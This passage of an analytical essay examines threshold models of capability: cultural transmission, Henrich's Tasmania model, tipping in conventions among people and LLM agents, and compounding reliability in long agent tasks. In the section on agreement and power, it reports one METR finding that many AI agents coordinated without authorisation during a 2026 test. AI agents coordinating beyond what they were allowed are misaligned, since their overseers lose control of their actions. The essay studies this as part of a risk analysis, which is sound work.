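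The position of this threshold follows largely from how the model is set up. Every event that isn't a loss adds a skill, so the number of skills changes by roughly 1 − 2 × (loss rate) per event. At a loss rate of 0.6, losses outnumber gains, and at 0.4 the group gains about 1,000 skills over the whole run. Almost any quantity that can grow and shrink would have a threshold where gains equal losses. Lewis and Laland also ran simulations in which the four rates varied independently, and the loss rate still mattered most. But they acknowledge that nobody has measured the copying fidelity of different species. A threshold in fidelity is plausible, but we don't know how far below it chimpanzees are.

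The threshold may also depend on how a population starts out learning. In the simulations of *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, brain size and social learning evolve together. When most individuals already learned from others at the start, large brains and heavy reliance on social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions once copying fidelity exceeded 85%. The threshold rose to nearly 100% when most individuals initially learned by themselves, the more plausible starting point according to the paper. An animal that learns little from its neighbours gains nothing from copying them slightly better, so selection does not favour better copying.

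*The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) likewise finds that accurate copying evolves only under certain conditions, for instance when learning alone lowers an animal's chances of surviving and reproducing. If these conditions are hard to meet, that would explain why few of the many animals that learn from one another build on what they learn. It would also lend some support to the explanation to which Ngo gave 40%, that advanced cultural skills are of little use to an animal whose other abilities are well below ours.

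### How many people does a skill need?

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a different threshold, in the number of people who learn from one another. In the model in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004), each of N learners copies the most skilled person in the group. A typical learner falls short of that person by an amount α, but results vary, with a spread β, and a few learners do better than the person they copied, through luck or experiment. The next generation then copies the best of them.

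Henrich assumes that results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The best of N results from such a curve exceeds the typical result by β(0.577 + ln N) on average, where ln is the natural logarithm. From one generation to the next, the group's average skill therefore changes by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

The loss from imperfect copying pulls skill down, and the chance of an exceptional learner pulls it up. The two balance at a critical population of

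N* = e^(α/β − 0.577).

Below the critical population, the skill gets worse every generation until people give it up for something easier. The critical population rises steeply with the ratio α/β, which measures how hard the skill is to copy. The table applies the formulas to Henrich's example, a fall from 4,000 learners to 1,000.

| Difficulty of the skill (α/β) | Critical population | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 1,000 learners |
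|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 616 | +1.9β | +0.5β |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.9β | −0.5β |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.1β | −1.5β |

The same fall in population slows progress in the easiest skill but turns progress into decay in the next easiest. Better copying can make up for having far fewer learners, because the formula uses only the logarithm of their number. Doubling the number of learners adds 0.69β. Cutting the typical copying loss from 8β to 7β adds β, as much as multiplying the number of learners by 2.7.

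### The Tasmanian case

Henrich built the model to explain the history of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. About 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. He estimates that about 800 of them were potential learners of a given skill, after leaving out children, older people, and whichever sex didn't practise it. The Tasmanians' toolkit had only about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and fishing spears.

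Some of the difference seems to be due to Tasmanians losing skills they once had. At Rocky Cape, in northern Tasmania, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago, and none from a few centuries later. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites at about the same time. Stone tools, which Henrich thinks are easier to learn to make, improved slightly.

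A cold climate doesn't seem to explain this. The people of Tierra del Fuego lived further south, in similar country, and used bows, nets and harpoons. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. They outnumbered the Tasmanians by at least two to one and were in contact with larger groups to the north.

If Henrich is right, the Tasmanians lost much of what they had been able to do because the group they learned from had shrunk, even though their brains were like everyone else's. But other researchers dispute most of the evidence. In *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), the anthropologist Dwight Read argued that the Tasmanians' tools were good enough for the tasks they faced. In his view, people are more likely to lose a skill because they change how they get their food than because they run out of experts to copy.

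Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) went further in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, arguing that bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Bone points were simple to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The model predicts that the hardest skills are lost first, yet the Tasmanians still made woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes after giving up bone points, and all of these are harder to make. It is even in doubt whether the Tasmanians had caught the fish whose bones were found, since Henrich mentions a proposal that the bones came from the stomachs of seals.

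Vaesen and colleagues also found eight studies that had compared population size with at least one other possible cause of cultural complexity. Two, covering 10 fishing and farming groups in Oceania and 45 small food-producing societies on several continents, found that larger populations had more complex tools. The other six found no effect of population, and in most of them complexity correlated with environmental risk.

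The critics also objected to the mathematics. In small societies children often learn mainly from their parents, not from the best performer in the group, and simulations in which everyone copies a parent show no effect of population size. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues gave their strongest reply to this objection in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016). If people copy the best performer only some of the time, and otherwise copy a parent, skills change more slowly but the critical population stays the same. The effect vanishes only if nobody learns from an expert outside the family, and fieldwork shows that foragers do learn from such experts. Vaesen, one of the critics, had himself reported in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012) that the model largely held up under more cautious assumptions.

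Henrich and colleagues reply that most of the negative studies of real societies counted the wrong people. They argue that the relevant population is everyone who exchanges knowledge, which can be far more people than one tribe. This fits the theory but makes it hard to test, because researchers seldom know who was in contact with whom. Henrich and colleagues left Tasmania for a separate paper and wrote that little depends on the Tasmanian case.

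Laboratory results on group size are also mixed. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of experiments on cultural evolution, reports that improvements build up more readily in larger or partly connected groups. But in the paper-plane experiment in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, planes flew further over the generations when each person saw one predecessor's plane, but not when each person saw two or four. Participants who saw more planes may have had too many designs to keep in mind. Overall, the model's logic is sound, but Tasmania is weak evidence for it, and nobody has shown that real societies were close to a critical size.

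### When grammar becomes worth having

Language is humans' most powerful means of accurate copying, and it may have its own threshold. In *The evolution of syntactic communication* (2000), the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak, Joshua Plotkin and Vincent Jansen asked when it is advantageous to build messages out of parts. An animal can have one signal for each event, such as "leopard coming" or "leopard leaving", or it can combine separate words for things and actions.

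With *n* things and *m* actions, a speaker needs *n* × *m* whole signals to cover every event, but only *n* + *m* words:

| Things | Actions | Whole signals | Separate words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 20 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 100 |

In the smallest case, grammar saves nothing and still has to be learned. It can help with larger vocabularies, because children can learn only the signals they hear often enough. In the model, a word survives only if each person who knows it passes it on to more than one other person on average. If a community talks about all 100 events in the third row equally often, each whole signal makes up 1% of what a child hears, but each noun occurs in 10% of messages. So the nouns and verbs can survive in a community where most of the whole signals would be forgotten.

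Nowak and his co-authors concluded that natural selection favours grammar only when the number of messages worth sending exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on which events occur and matter. An animal that needs only to warn of a leopard, an eagle or a snake does better with a separate call for each than with grammar. Once a species has passed the threshold, grammar also lets it express and understand messages that nobody has sent before, although grammar wasn't selected for that ability.

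In this model, a gradual change in the number of topics suddenly makes grammar worthwhile. This fits the observation that no other animal has a language like ours, although many have calls. But the model shows only when selection would favour grammar, not how large a change in the brain grammar required, so it can't show that the change was small.

### Comparing children with apes

If humans' advantage began with learning from others, young children should outdo apes at social tasks before they outdo them at other tasks. Esther Herrmann, Tomasello and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) by giving the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tests involved finding hidden rewards, comparing quantities and choosing suitable tools. The social tests involved copying a solution,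 understanding gestures and working out what someone was trying to do.

| Group | Physical tests correct | Social tests correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

The children beat the orangutans on both kinds of test, but they beat the chimpanzees only on the social tests. If humans were simply more intelligent all round, the children should have beaten both species on both. The results suggest that a talent for learning from others comes first and that much of the rest of human ability is built on it.

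These results call for caution because the experimenters were human, so the apes had to read the intentions of another species while the children dealt with their own. The children had also spent more than two years among people who talked to them, which makes it hard to separate what they were born with from what they had learned. The toddlers and chimpanzees scored equally on the physical tests, but most of the chimpanzees were much older, and adult humans would have done far better than any ape.

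Lewis Dean, Laland and colleagues later tested whether members of a group would build on one another's discoveries. For *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), they made a puzzle box with three stages. Sliding a door gave a modest reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to a better one, and turning a dial gave access to the best. Each stage required the one before it. They gave the box to groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys, and three- and four-year-old children.

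After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage. No capuchin had reached it after 53 hours. The children had two and a half hours, and in five of the eight groups at least two of them reached it. The children showed one another what to do, talked about it, copied one another and sometimes gave away stickers they had won. Lewis and Laland note that the children who got furthest had received such help, whereas the chimpanzees and capuchins showed no such pattern.

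That is a correlation, because Dean and his colleagues didn't decide which children would receive help. A child who gets on well with others may learn faster for reasons besides the help. Other experiments suggest that teaching isn't necessary. According to *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, people can improve a product over several generations when they see only their predecessors' finished products, though teaching helps, perhaps most with more advanced skills.

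Even some animals can build a little on what they learn from each other. In experiments with homing pigeons, an experienced bird flies with a naive one, which then flies with another naive bird, and the route home gets shorter from one generation to the next. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* reproduced the effect with simulated birds that had no language and almost no thought. Success is easy to measure for a route, but there is little room for improvement, so the process soon stops. *Beyond social learning* (2021) attributes the human difference partly to cognitive flexibility, arguing that cumulative culture depends on it as much as on copying, since a group of perfect imitators would never change anything. The evidence fits a combination of several abilities better than a single threshold in copying.

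### Would language be a threshold for AI?

Our ancestors had little knowledge to pass on, so better communication brought them little benefit, and because they communicated poorly, they accumulated little knowledge. Language models never had this problem, because their developers trained them from the beginning on an enormous record of human writing. The models gradually became better at using it. For this reason, Yudkowsky and Soares concede on the website of If Anyone Builds It that language may not be a threshold for AI.

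Some researchers suspect that poor long-term memory and an inability to keep learning may be holding AI back. A person who starts a job gets better at it for months, but a language model normally stops learning after training. It can use information from the current conversation, but the conversation doesn't change its parameters.

This makes AI very uneven at passing on culture. A trained model is a file that can be copied, so everything it learned in training passes to every copy with *p* = 1, which no human teacher has achieved. But by default, what one copy learns while in use passes to the others with *p* = 0.

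In the 2025 paper *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues scored models on ten broad abilities, based on a standard psychological theory of human intelligence. GPT-5 did well on some, including mathematics and general knowledge, but scored at or near zero for storing new long-term memories.

Developers partly fill the gap by letting a model write notes for later use. The quality of the notes then depends on how faithfully the model copies them. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), by Qizheng Zhang and colleagues, describes a model that rewrote its whole file of lessons after each task. At one point the file was 18,282 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and the model got 66.7% of its tasks right. The next rewrite shortened the file to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model achieved with no notes. Zhang and colleagues got better results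 by having the model add and correct individual entries instead, which reduced what Lewis and Laland call the loss rate.

Written notes may not be enough to pass on a skill. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagined teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, sending him away at the first mistake, and handing written instructions to the next student. No one would learn to play that way, however good the instructions were. He expected models to become much more valuable all at once when developers found a way for them to learn from practice, partly because copies doing different jobs could pool what they learned.

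Henrich's model gives some idea of how much AI copies would gain by pooling what they learn. Its assumption that everyone copies the best performer is doubtful for foragers but realistic for software. Going from 1,000 learners to a million would add 6.9β to each generation's progress. The larger group could then sustain skills far harder to pass on than 1,000 learners could. That effect is large, but it would require a thousandfold increase in learners and a reliable way to merge what the copies had learned.

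By December 2025 Patel no longer expected a single breakthrough. In *Thoughts on AI progress*, he predicted that companies would soon release something they called continual learning and that it would be real progress, but that learning on the job as well as a person does might take another five to ten years. He compared continual learning to models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt, which was already impressive in GPT-3 in 2020 and has kept improving. Gradual progress seems more likely than a single breakthrough, since partial forms of memory are already in use and each improvement to them is useful. There could still be a threshold, because a store of lessons that loses entries slightly faster than it gains them stays small, and a modest improvement could be enough to make it grow.

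The usual measures of progress would be slow to show such a change. METR's time horizons kept lengthening through 2025 even though models did not learn permanently from their work. But a model starts each METR task with no memory of the others, so the tests would not measure a system's ability to improve with each job it did.

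## How can a small change tip a group into acting together?

The members of a group can all want the same thing and still fail to act. For example, every worker in a factory may be willing to strike if enough others do, but they may all keep working because nobody will go first. If something makes them act together, the group becomes far more powerful, even though no member has become stronger or smarter.

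Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) showed that a very small change can tip a group into acting together. In the sociologist's model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. A threshold here describes a person's caution, not their ability.

### One person in a crowd of a hundred

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might break out. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, and then the person with threshold 2 sees two and joins. The riot grows by one person at a time until all 100 have joined.

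If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the person with a threshold of 0 still breaks a window, but nobody joins because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, but the number of rioters falls from 100 to one.

Granovetter pointed out that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as respectable citizens watching a lone troublemaker. Someone who surveyed both crowds beforehand and averaged the answers could not have predicted that they would behave differently.

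The same reasoning works for any mix of thresholds. If a share *r* of the crowd is rioting, the share rioting a moment later is F(*r*), the proportion of people whose threshold is *r* or less. The riot stops growing when F(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter applied this to a more natural crowd, in which thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation, which measures how much the thresholds vary, is 10, the equation gives about one rioter. It gives two at 11, four at 12, and nearly everyone just above 12.2.

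These crowds differ only in how cautious their members are, but ability could have the same effect. People who are better at communicating, or at judging what others will do, might be willing to act with slightly fewer companions. In the crowd with a standard deviation of 12, lowering everyone's threshold by half a person increases the number of rioters from four to nearly 100. If a small gain in each member's ability caused that change, the group would have crossed a capability threshold.

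Chance also affects whether a crowd riots. Suppose a city has equal numbers of people at each threshold from 0 to 99, and crowds of 100 form at random. Granovetter calculated that 37% of these crowds would contain nobody willing to start a riot. Another 14% would have one person willing to start but nobody with a threshold of 1 to join them. About half the crowds would therefore produce at most one rioter, and the city could have a riot one week and none the next without any change in people's attitudes.

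Real people don't follow their thresholds so exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let simulated people act too early or too late about 3% of the time on average. They drew the thresholds for crowds of 100 from the bell curve at its critical standard deviation, 12.2. When people followed their thresholds exactly, a quarter of the riots spread to nearly everyone and the rest failed. With errors, practically every riot spread to everyone within 25 steps, because sooner or later someone happened to act early where the riot would otherwise have stalled. Outcomes in groups of ten remained hard to predict.

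This weakens the lesson that one missing person can prevent a riot, at least for large crowds. But Macy and Evtushenko also found that random behaviour could set off riots in crowds that had too few people willing to start one. In their version of the model, crowds can still tip, and someone who knows everyone's threshold can still fail to predict it.

### How large a minority can overturn a convention?

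Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested tipping with 194 people recruited online and divided into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, and each partner typed a name for a face on the screen. Both won ten cents if the names matched and lost ten cents if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers' confederates in the group then began to insist on a different name.

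In five groups, the confederates made up at most 21% of the members, and they failed every time. By the end, an average of only 6% of the other participants were using the new name. In the other five groups, the confederates made up between 25% and 31% of the members, and between 72% and 100% of the other participants adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, the group that succeeded had only one more confederate than the group that failed.

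A simple model explains why a minority can be enough. Each person remembers the last 12 names that partners used and picks the most common one. Suppose that a share *c* of the group is committed to the new name, and that the new name makes up a share *x* of all the names in use. Let *g*(*x*) be the chance that the new name is the most common among 12 random ones, with a coin toss to settle ties. The group is stable when

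*x* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *g*(*x*).

Solving this for different values of *c* gives the following results:

| Committed minority | Others who use the new name in the long run |
|---|---|
| 20% | about 2% |
| 22% | about 3% |
| 24% | about 7% |
| 25% | all |

Even a small minority wins over a few people who happen to meet several of its members in a row. These converts then help to persuade others. If the minority's size is below the tipping point, converts drift back as fast as new ones appear, but above it, each group of converts brings in a larger one. The *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018) report simulations with 1,000 people in which the tipping point fell between 24.1% and 24.2%.

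Centola and his co-authors don't regard 25% as a universal figure. In their simulations, people who remembered their last 100 partners changed only when the minority reached about 40%. If people liked the new convention twice as much as the old one, a minority of less than 10% was enough. The participants in the experiment were strangers with no attachment to either name, whereas people often care about the conventions they follow in real life. The experiment is good evidence that tipping points exist, but we can't use it to work out where the tipping point is for any particular custom.

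### How many AI agents can agree?

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) asked whether groups of language models could reach agreement without a leader. They tested ten models from 2023 and 2024. Each group consisted of copies of one model, evenly split at the start between two meaningless labels, such as "k" and "z". At each step, one agent saw a list of the other agents and their current labels, then chose its own. It had no memory of earlier steps and no reason to prefer either label.

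With 50 agents, the groups running Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo became unanimous in all 20 runs. Those running the weaker Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. For nearly all the models, the chance that an agent chose a given label followed the same S-shaped curve:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−2β*m*)).

Here *m* is the label's lead, which is 0.2 if 60% of the agents support it and 40% don't, and β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. When β is 0, the agent chooses between the two labels at random. When β is 1, an agent that sees a 60:40 split joins the majority about 60% of the time, which preserves the split. A lead can grow only if β is above 1.

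Unanimity requires more than that. When almost everyone agrees, each agent still strays with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N × e^(−2β) strays at any time. It is likely to become unanimous only if this number is below one, which puts the largest group that can agree at roughly

N = e^(2β).

An increase of 0.35 in β therefore doubles the largest group. For most models, β also fell as the group grew, so De Marzo and colleagues measured it at different group sizes to find each model's limit.

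| Model | Largest group that could agree | β at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | more than 1,000 | not reached |

The limit rose roughly exponentially with the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. If that relation is real, a small gain in ability goes with a large increase in the size of a group that can act together. But the fit is loose. GPT-4o came out a month after this version of GPT-4 Turbo, yet its limit was less than a tenth as large. The experimenters also tested 1,000 copies of GPT-4 Turbo only once.

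The test may also not measure ability. A one-line program that always chose the more popular label would bring a group of any size to agreement without being intelligent. When the researchers asked which letter was more common in a nearly balanced list of 501 letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 75%, so an inability to count doesn't explain why the weaker models failed. GPT-4 Turbo was more inclined to go along with the majority, which may be a by-product of its training.

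The comparison with humans in the paper's title is weaker still. It relies on Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 200 personal relationships. No people took part in the experiment, and a person who could see everyone's choice would have little trouble following a majority of any size.

### Conventions among AI agents

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, gave language models a task much closer to the one that Centola's team, which included Baronchelli, had given people. In each game, two agents from a group of 24 each chose a letter, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five games, and the instructions didn't mention that it belonged to a group. The agents settled on a shared letter with all four models tested, and within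 about 15 rounds with three of them. A group of 200 agents running Llama 3 also settled on a shared letter in a further test.

The groups also developed preferences that their members didn't have. Given a choice between Q and M, an agent with no memory chose each about half the time, but groups running Llama 3 or Llama 3.1 settled on M in all 40 runs. The preference came from how agents reacted to mixed experiences. A Llama 3.1 agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time, while one with the mirror-image history chose Q only 45% of the time. Testing agents individually before they had played would not have revealed the preference.

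Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always played the other letter, to see how many it took to overturn a convention.

| Model | Agents in group | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The tipping point depended heavily on the model and on which letter the group already used. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any pressure. The tipping point showed no clear trend with ability, since groups of the newer Llama 3.1 were harder to move away from M than Llama 3 groups but easier to move away from Q. These figures come from ten runs per experiment, or three for Llama 3, and in every group, copies of a single model met at random.

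Critics suggested that the models might be repeating patterns from their training data, which may include descriptions of such games. Ashery and his co-authors had tried to prevent this by rewording the instructions and replacing the letters with random strings, and the groups still developed shared preferences. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) responds to the criticism but accepts that more work is needed. The objection matters little to the question of power, because the group still reaches agreement even if its models do so by imitating old examples.

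*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports that, in groups of people and AI agents, the people adjusted to the agents more than the agents adjusted to them. With enough agents, the group moved towards the descriptions the agents already used. The agents had some of the effect of Centola's confederates, although they did adjust somewhat to the people. A weaker model had much less influence, and groups that included it reached nearly as much consensus as groups led by people. This links a model's ability to its influence more directly than the letter games do, but a comparison of two models can't show whether influence rises suddenly or steadily with ability.

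### From agreement to power

Tipping in simple agreement games is well supported. It follows from several different models, and experimenters have produced it in groups of people and groups of AI agents. The claim that groups gain power in the same way is an inference, and its strength depends on what the group is trying to do.

The success of a strike or a riot depends mostly on how many people take part, so a small change that tips the group into acting together also greatly changes what it can achieve. De Marzo and his co-authors give the example of trading programs that crash a market by all selling at once. But most large undertakings require people to do different things. Getting a thousand agents to choose the letter "k" doesn't show that they can divide up a job, notice one another's mistakes or keep to a plan when something goes wrong. Agreement also doesn't give a group skills it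 lacks, and a group with enough people to keep a skill alive won't necessarily use it together.

In August 2026, METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that large numbers of AI agents had coordinated without authorisation during a test that July. AI agents can therefore coordinate outside letter games. To find out whether a small gain in ability led them to do so, researchers would have to repeat the test with a series of slightly weaker models and see whether coordination faded gradually or stopped abruptly.

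## How does a small gain in reliability lengthen the plans an agent can complete?

A large job consists of many steps, and one bad step can spoil the result, whether one agent or a thousand carry it out. Agents that look almost equally good at single steps can therefore differ greatly in how long a plan they can finish.

### The compounding rule

Suppose that each step of a plan succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened at the earlier steps, and that a single failure ruins the plan. As in a chain of people copying a skill, *n* steps in a row all come out right with probability *p*ⁿ. The length that an agent completes half the time is the value of *n* at which *p*ⁿ = 0.5. Taking logarithms gives

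*n* = ln(0.5)/ln(*p*).

For a success rate of 80%, 0.8 replaces 0.5.

| Reliability per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 37% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 99% |

When errors are rare, an agent that gets each step right with probability *p* has an even chance of completing a plan of about 0.69/(1 − *p*) steps, so halving the error rate also doubles this length. The length rises smoothly with *p*, but a threshold appears when an outcome requires a plan of a fixed length. An agent with 90% reliability per step practically never finishes a 100-step plan, while one with 99.9% reliability finishes about 90% of the time. For an even chance of completing a 32-step attack on a simulated computer network, an agent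 would need 97.9% reliability per step. Marking a long answer correct only if every character is right creates the same effect.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used the rule to calculate how fast *p* must rise for the length of plans to keep doubling. An agent with a reliability of 50% per step completes a one-step plan half the time. To complete plans of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps half the time, it needs 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. Each doubling takes a smaller improvement than the last, so a test of single steps would show shrinking gains while the length of plans grew exponentially.

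*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) applies the same arithmetic to production. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Kremer modelled a product that takes *n* tasks, each done by a different worker. A worker's skill *q* is the share of the product's value that survives that worker's mistakes, and output is proportional to all the *q*s multiplied together. Ten workers with a skill of 0.95 preserve about 60% of the value and ten with a skill of 0.99 preserve about 90%, so a 4% increase in skill raises output by 51%.

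In Kremer's model, firms group skilled workers together because a careless worker reduces output more when the others are skilled. Small differences in skill can then produce large differences in pay and output between countries. The argument is theoretical, and Kremer supported it with broad patterns in wages and trade, not with measurements of *q*. In the model, a gain does not compound when only one worker improves. Replacing one of the ten 0.95 workers with a perfect one raises output by only about 5%. Improving an AI system that carries out every step itself is more like improving all the workers at once.

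### Slips in carrying out a simple plan

In 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that AI agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. An agent can fail a long task because it chose a bad plan or because it made a mistake while following a good one. Sinha and colleagues designed a test that isolates mistakes in following a plan. They gave a model a dictionary in which each five-letter word had a number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model saw one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model didn't need outside knowledge or a plan of its own.

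Sinha and colleagues tried this on two families of freely available models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and had them answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the smallest got the first step right nearly every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models went much longer without a mistake than smaller ones, although a single step was almost equally easy for all of them.

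A model with a constant 99% reliability would have lasted 69 turns. The real models became less accurate as they went along, so the rule's assumption of a constant *p* did not hold. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced each model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors. When the invented answers were all correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, apparently because the record had grown long. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose.

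Models with more than 200 billion parameters coped well with a long record but still did worse when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will continue one full of mistakes with more mistakes. Telling the models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem. However, language models don't always show this effect. Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer were as accurate after a record of only wrong answers as after a correct one.

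In another test, the models received many words at once and had to give the total. Without written reasoning, even very large models failed with more than six words. The table shows the longest lists that leading models of 2025 could add up with at least 80% accuracy when they reasoned first. The last column is calculated by applying the compounding rule in reverse.

| Model | Longest list | Implied reliability per step |
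|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

Telling GPT-5 apart from Claude 4 Sonnet would take thousands of single-step questions, yet GPT-5 could add up a list five times as long. This is the best direct evidence that tiny differences in reliability matter over many steps, but the task is unusually simple. An agent could split the list into parts and add them separately. METR doesn't count such work as long, and would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

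### Do AI agents have a half-life?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applied the compounding rule to METR's more realistic tasks. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. Its time horizon at 50% success is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

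Under the model, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon, or about a third of it. The 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, and each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, should make the horizon ten times shorter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an AI model from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

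Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate, fits other results less well. GPT-5's horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread. Ord's model would have put the 80% horizon at 44 minutes. In Ord's own comparison, the exponential curve fit the results of some AI models better than METR's logistic curve did, and others worse. It clearly failed for people, who succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they should have succeeded on 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%.

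At OpenAI, agents also succeed at long tasks more often than the rule predicts. *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 report from OpenAI, estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rule squares that figure to predict 21% for tasks twice as long, but the report's estimate for tasks of four to eight hours was 35%.

Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. By 2026 he had concluded that AI agents, too, become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Another analyst, Hamilton, had fitted the curve exp(−(*t*/*s*)^κ), where *t* is the task's length, *s* sets the time scale, and a κ below 1 is usually taken to mean a falling failure rate. Hamilton estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading AI models and about 0.37 for people.

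*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), which reports both results, shows that such curves can't support the conclusion. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of failing per minute on half of its tasks and a 5% chance on the other half. Overall, it succeeds on 79% of tasks lasting 10 minutes, 46% of those lasting 100 and 41% of those lasting 200. Success drops little between 100 and 200 minutes because the agent has already failed nearly all of the harder tasks by minute 100. This can make the agent look as if it had become more careful, even though its failure rate never changes within a task.

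Repeated runs can help separate these explanations. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on every task, two runs of the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time, compared with half the time if it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. Zhao applied this idea to METR's data. For the five leading models in an older release, the results were evidence against a failure rate that stays constant or falls during a task. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. These results may also mean only that human time is a loose measure of difficulty, so it is still unclear whether agents get more or less reliable as a task goes on.

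### Noticing mistakes and repeating them

The compounding rule treats every mistake as fatal, but a programmer who runs her code and sees it crash can fix it. Let *d* be the chance that an agent notices a mistake and tries the step again. A step now ruins the plan only if a mistake slips through, which happens with probability of about

(1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*).

An agent that gets 99% of steps right and never notices its mistakes completes 69 steps half the time. Halving its error rate extends this to 138. If it keeps the original error rate but catches nine in ten of its mistakes, it reaches about 690 steps, and if it catches 99 in 100, it reaches about 6,900. A modest improvement in checking can therefore lengthen plans far more than an ordinary improvement in skill. The two gains multiply, so an agent that halves both its error rate and the share of mistakes it misses gets four times as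 far.

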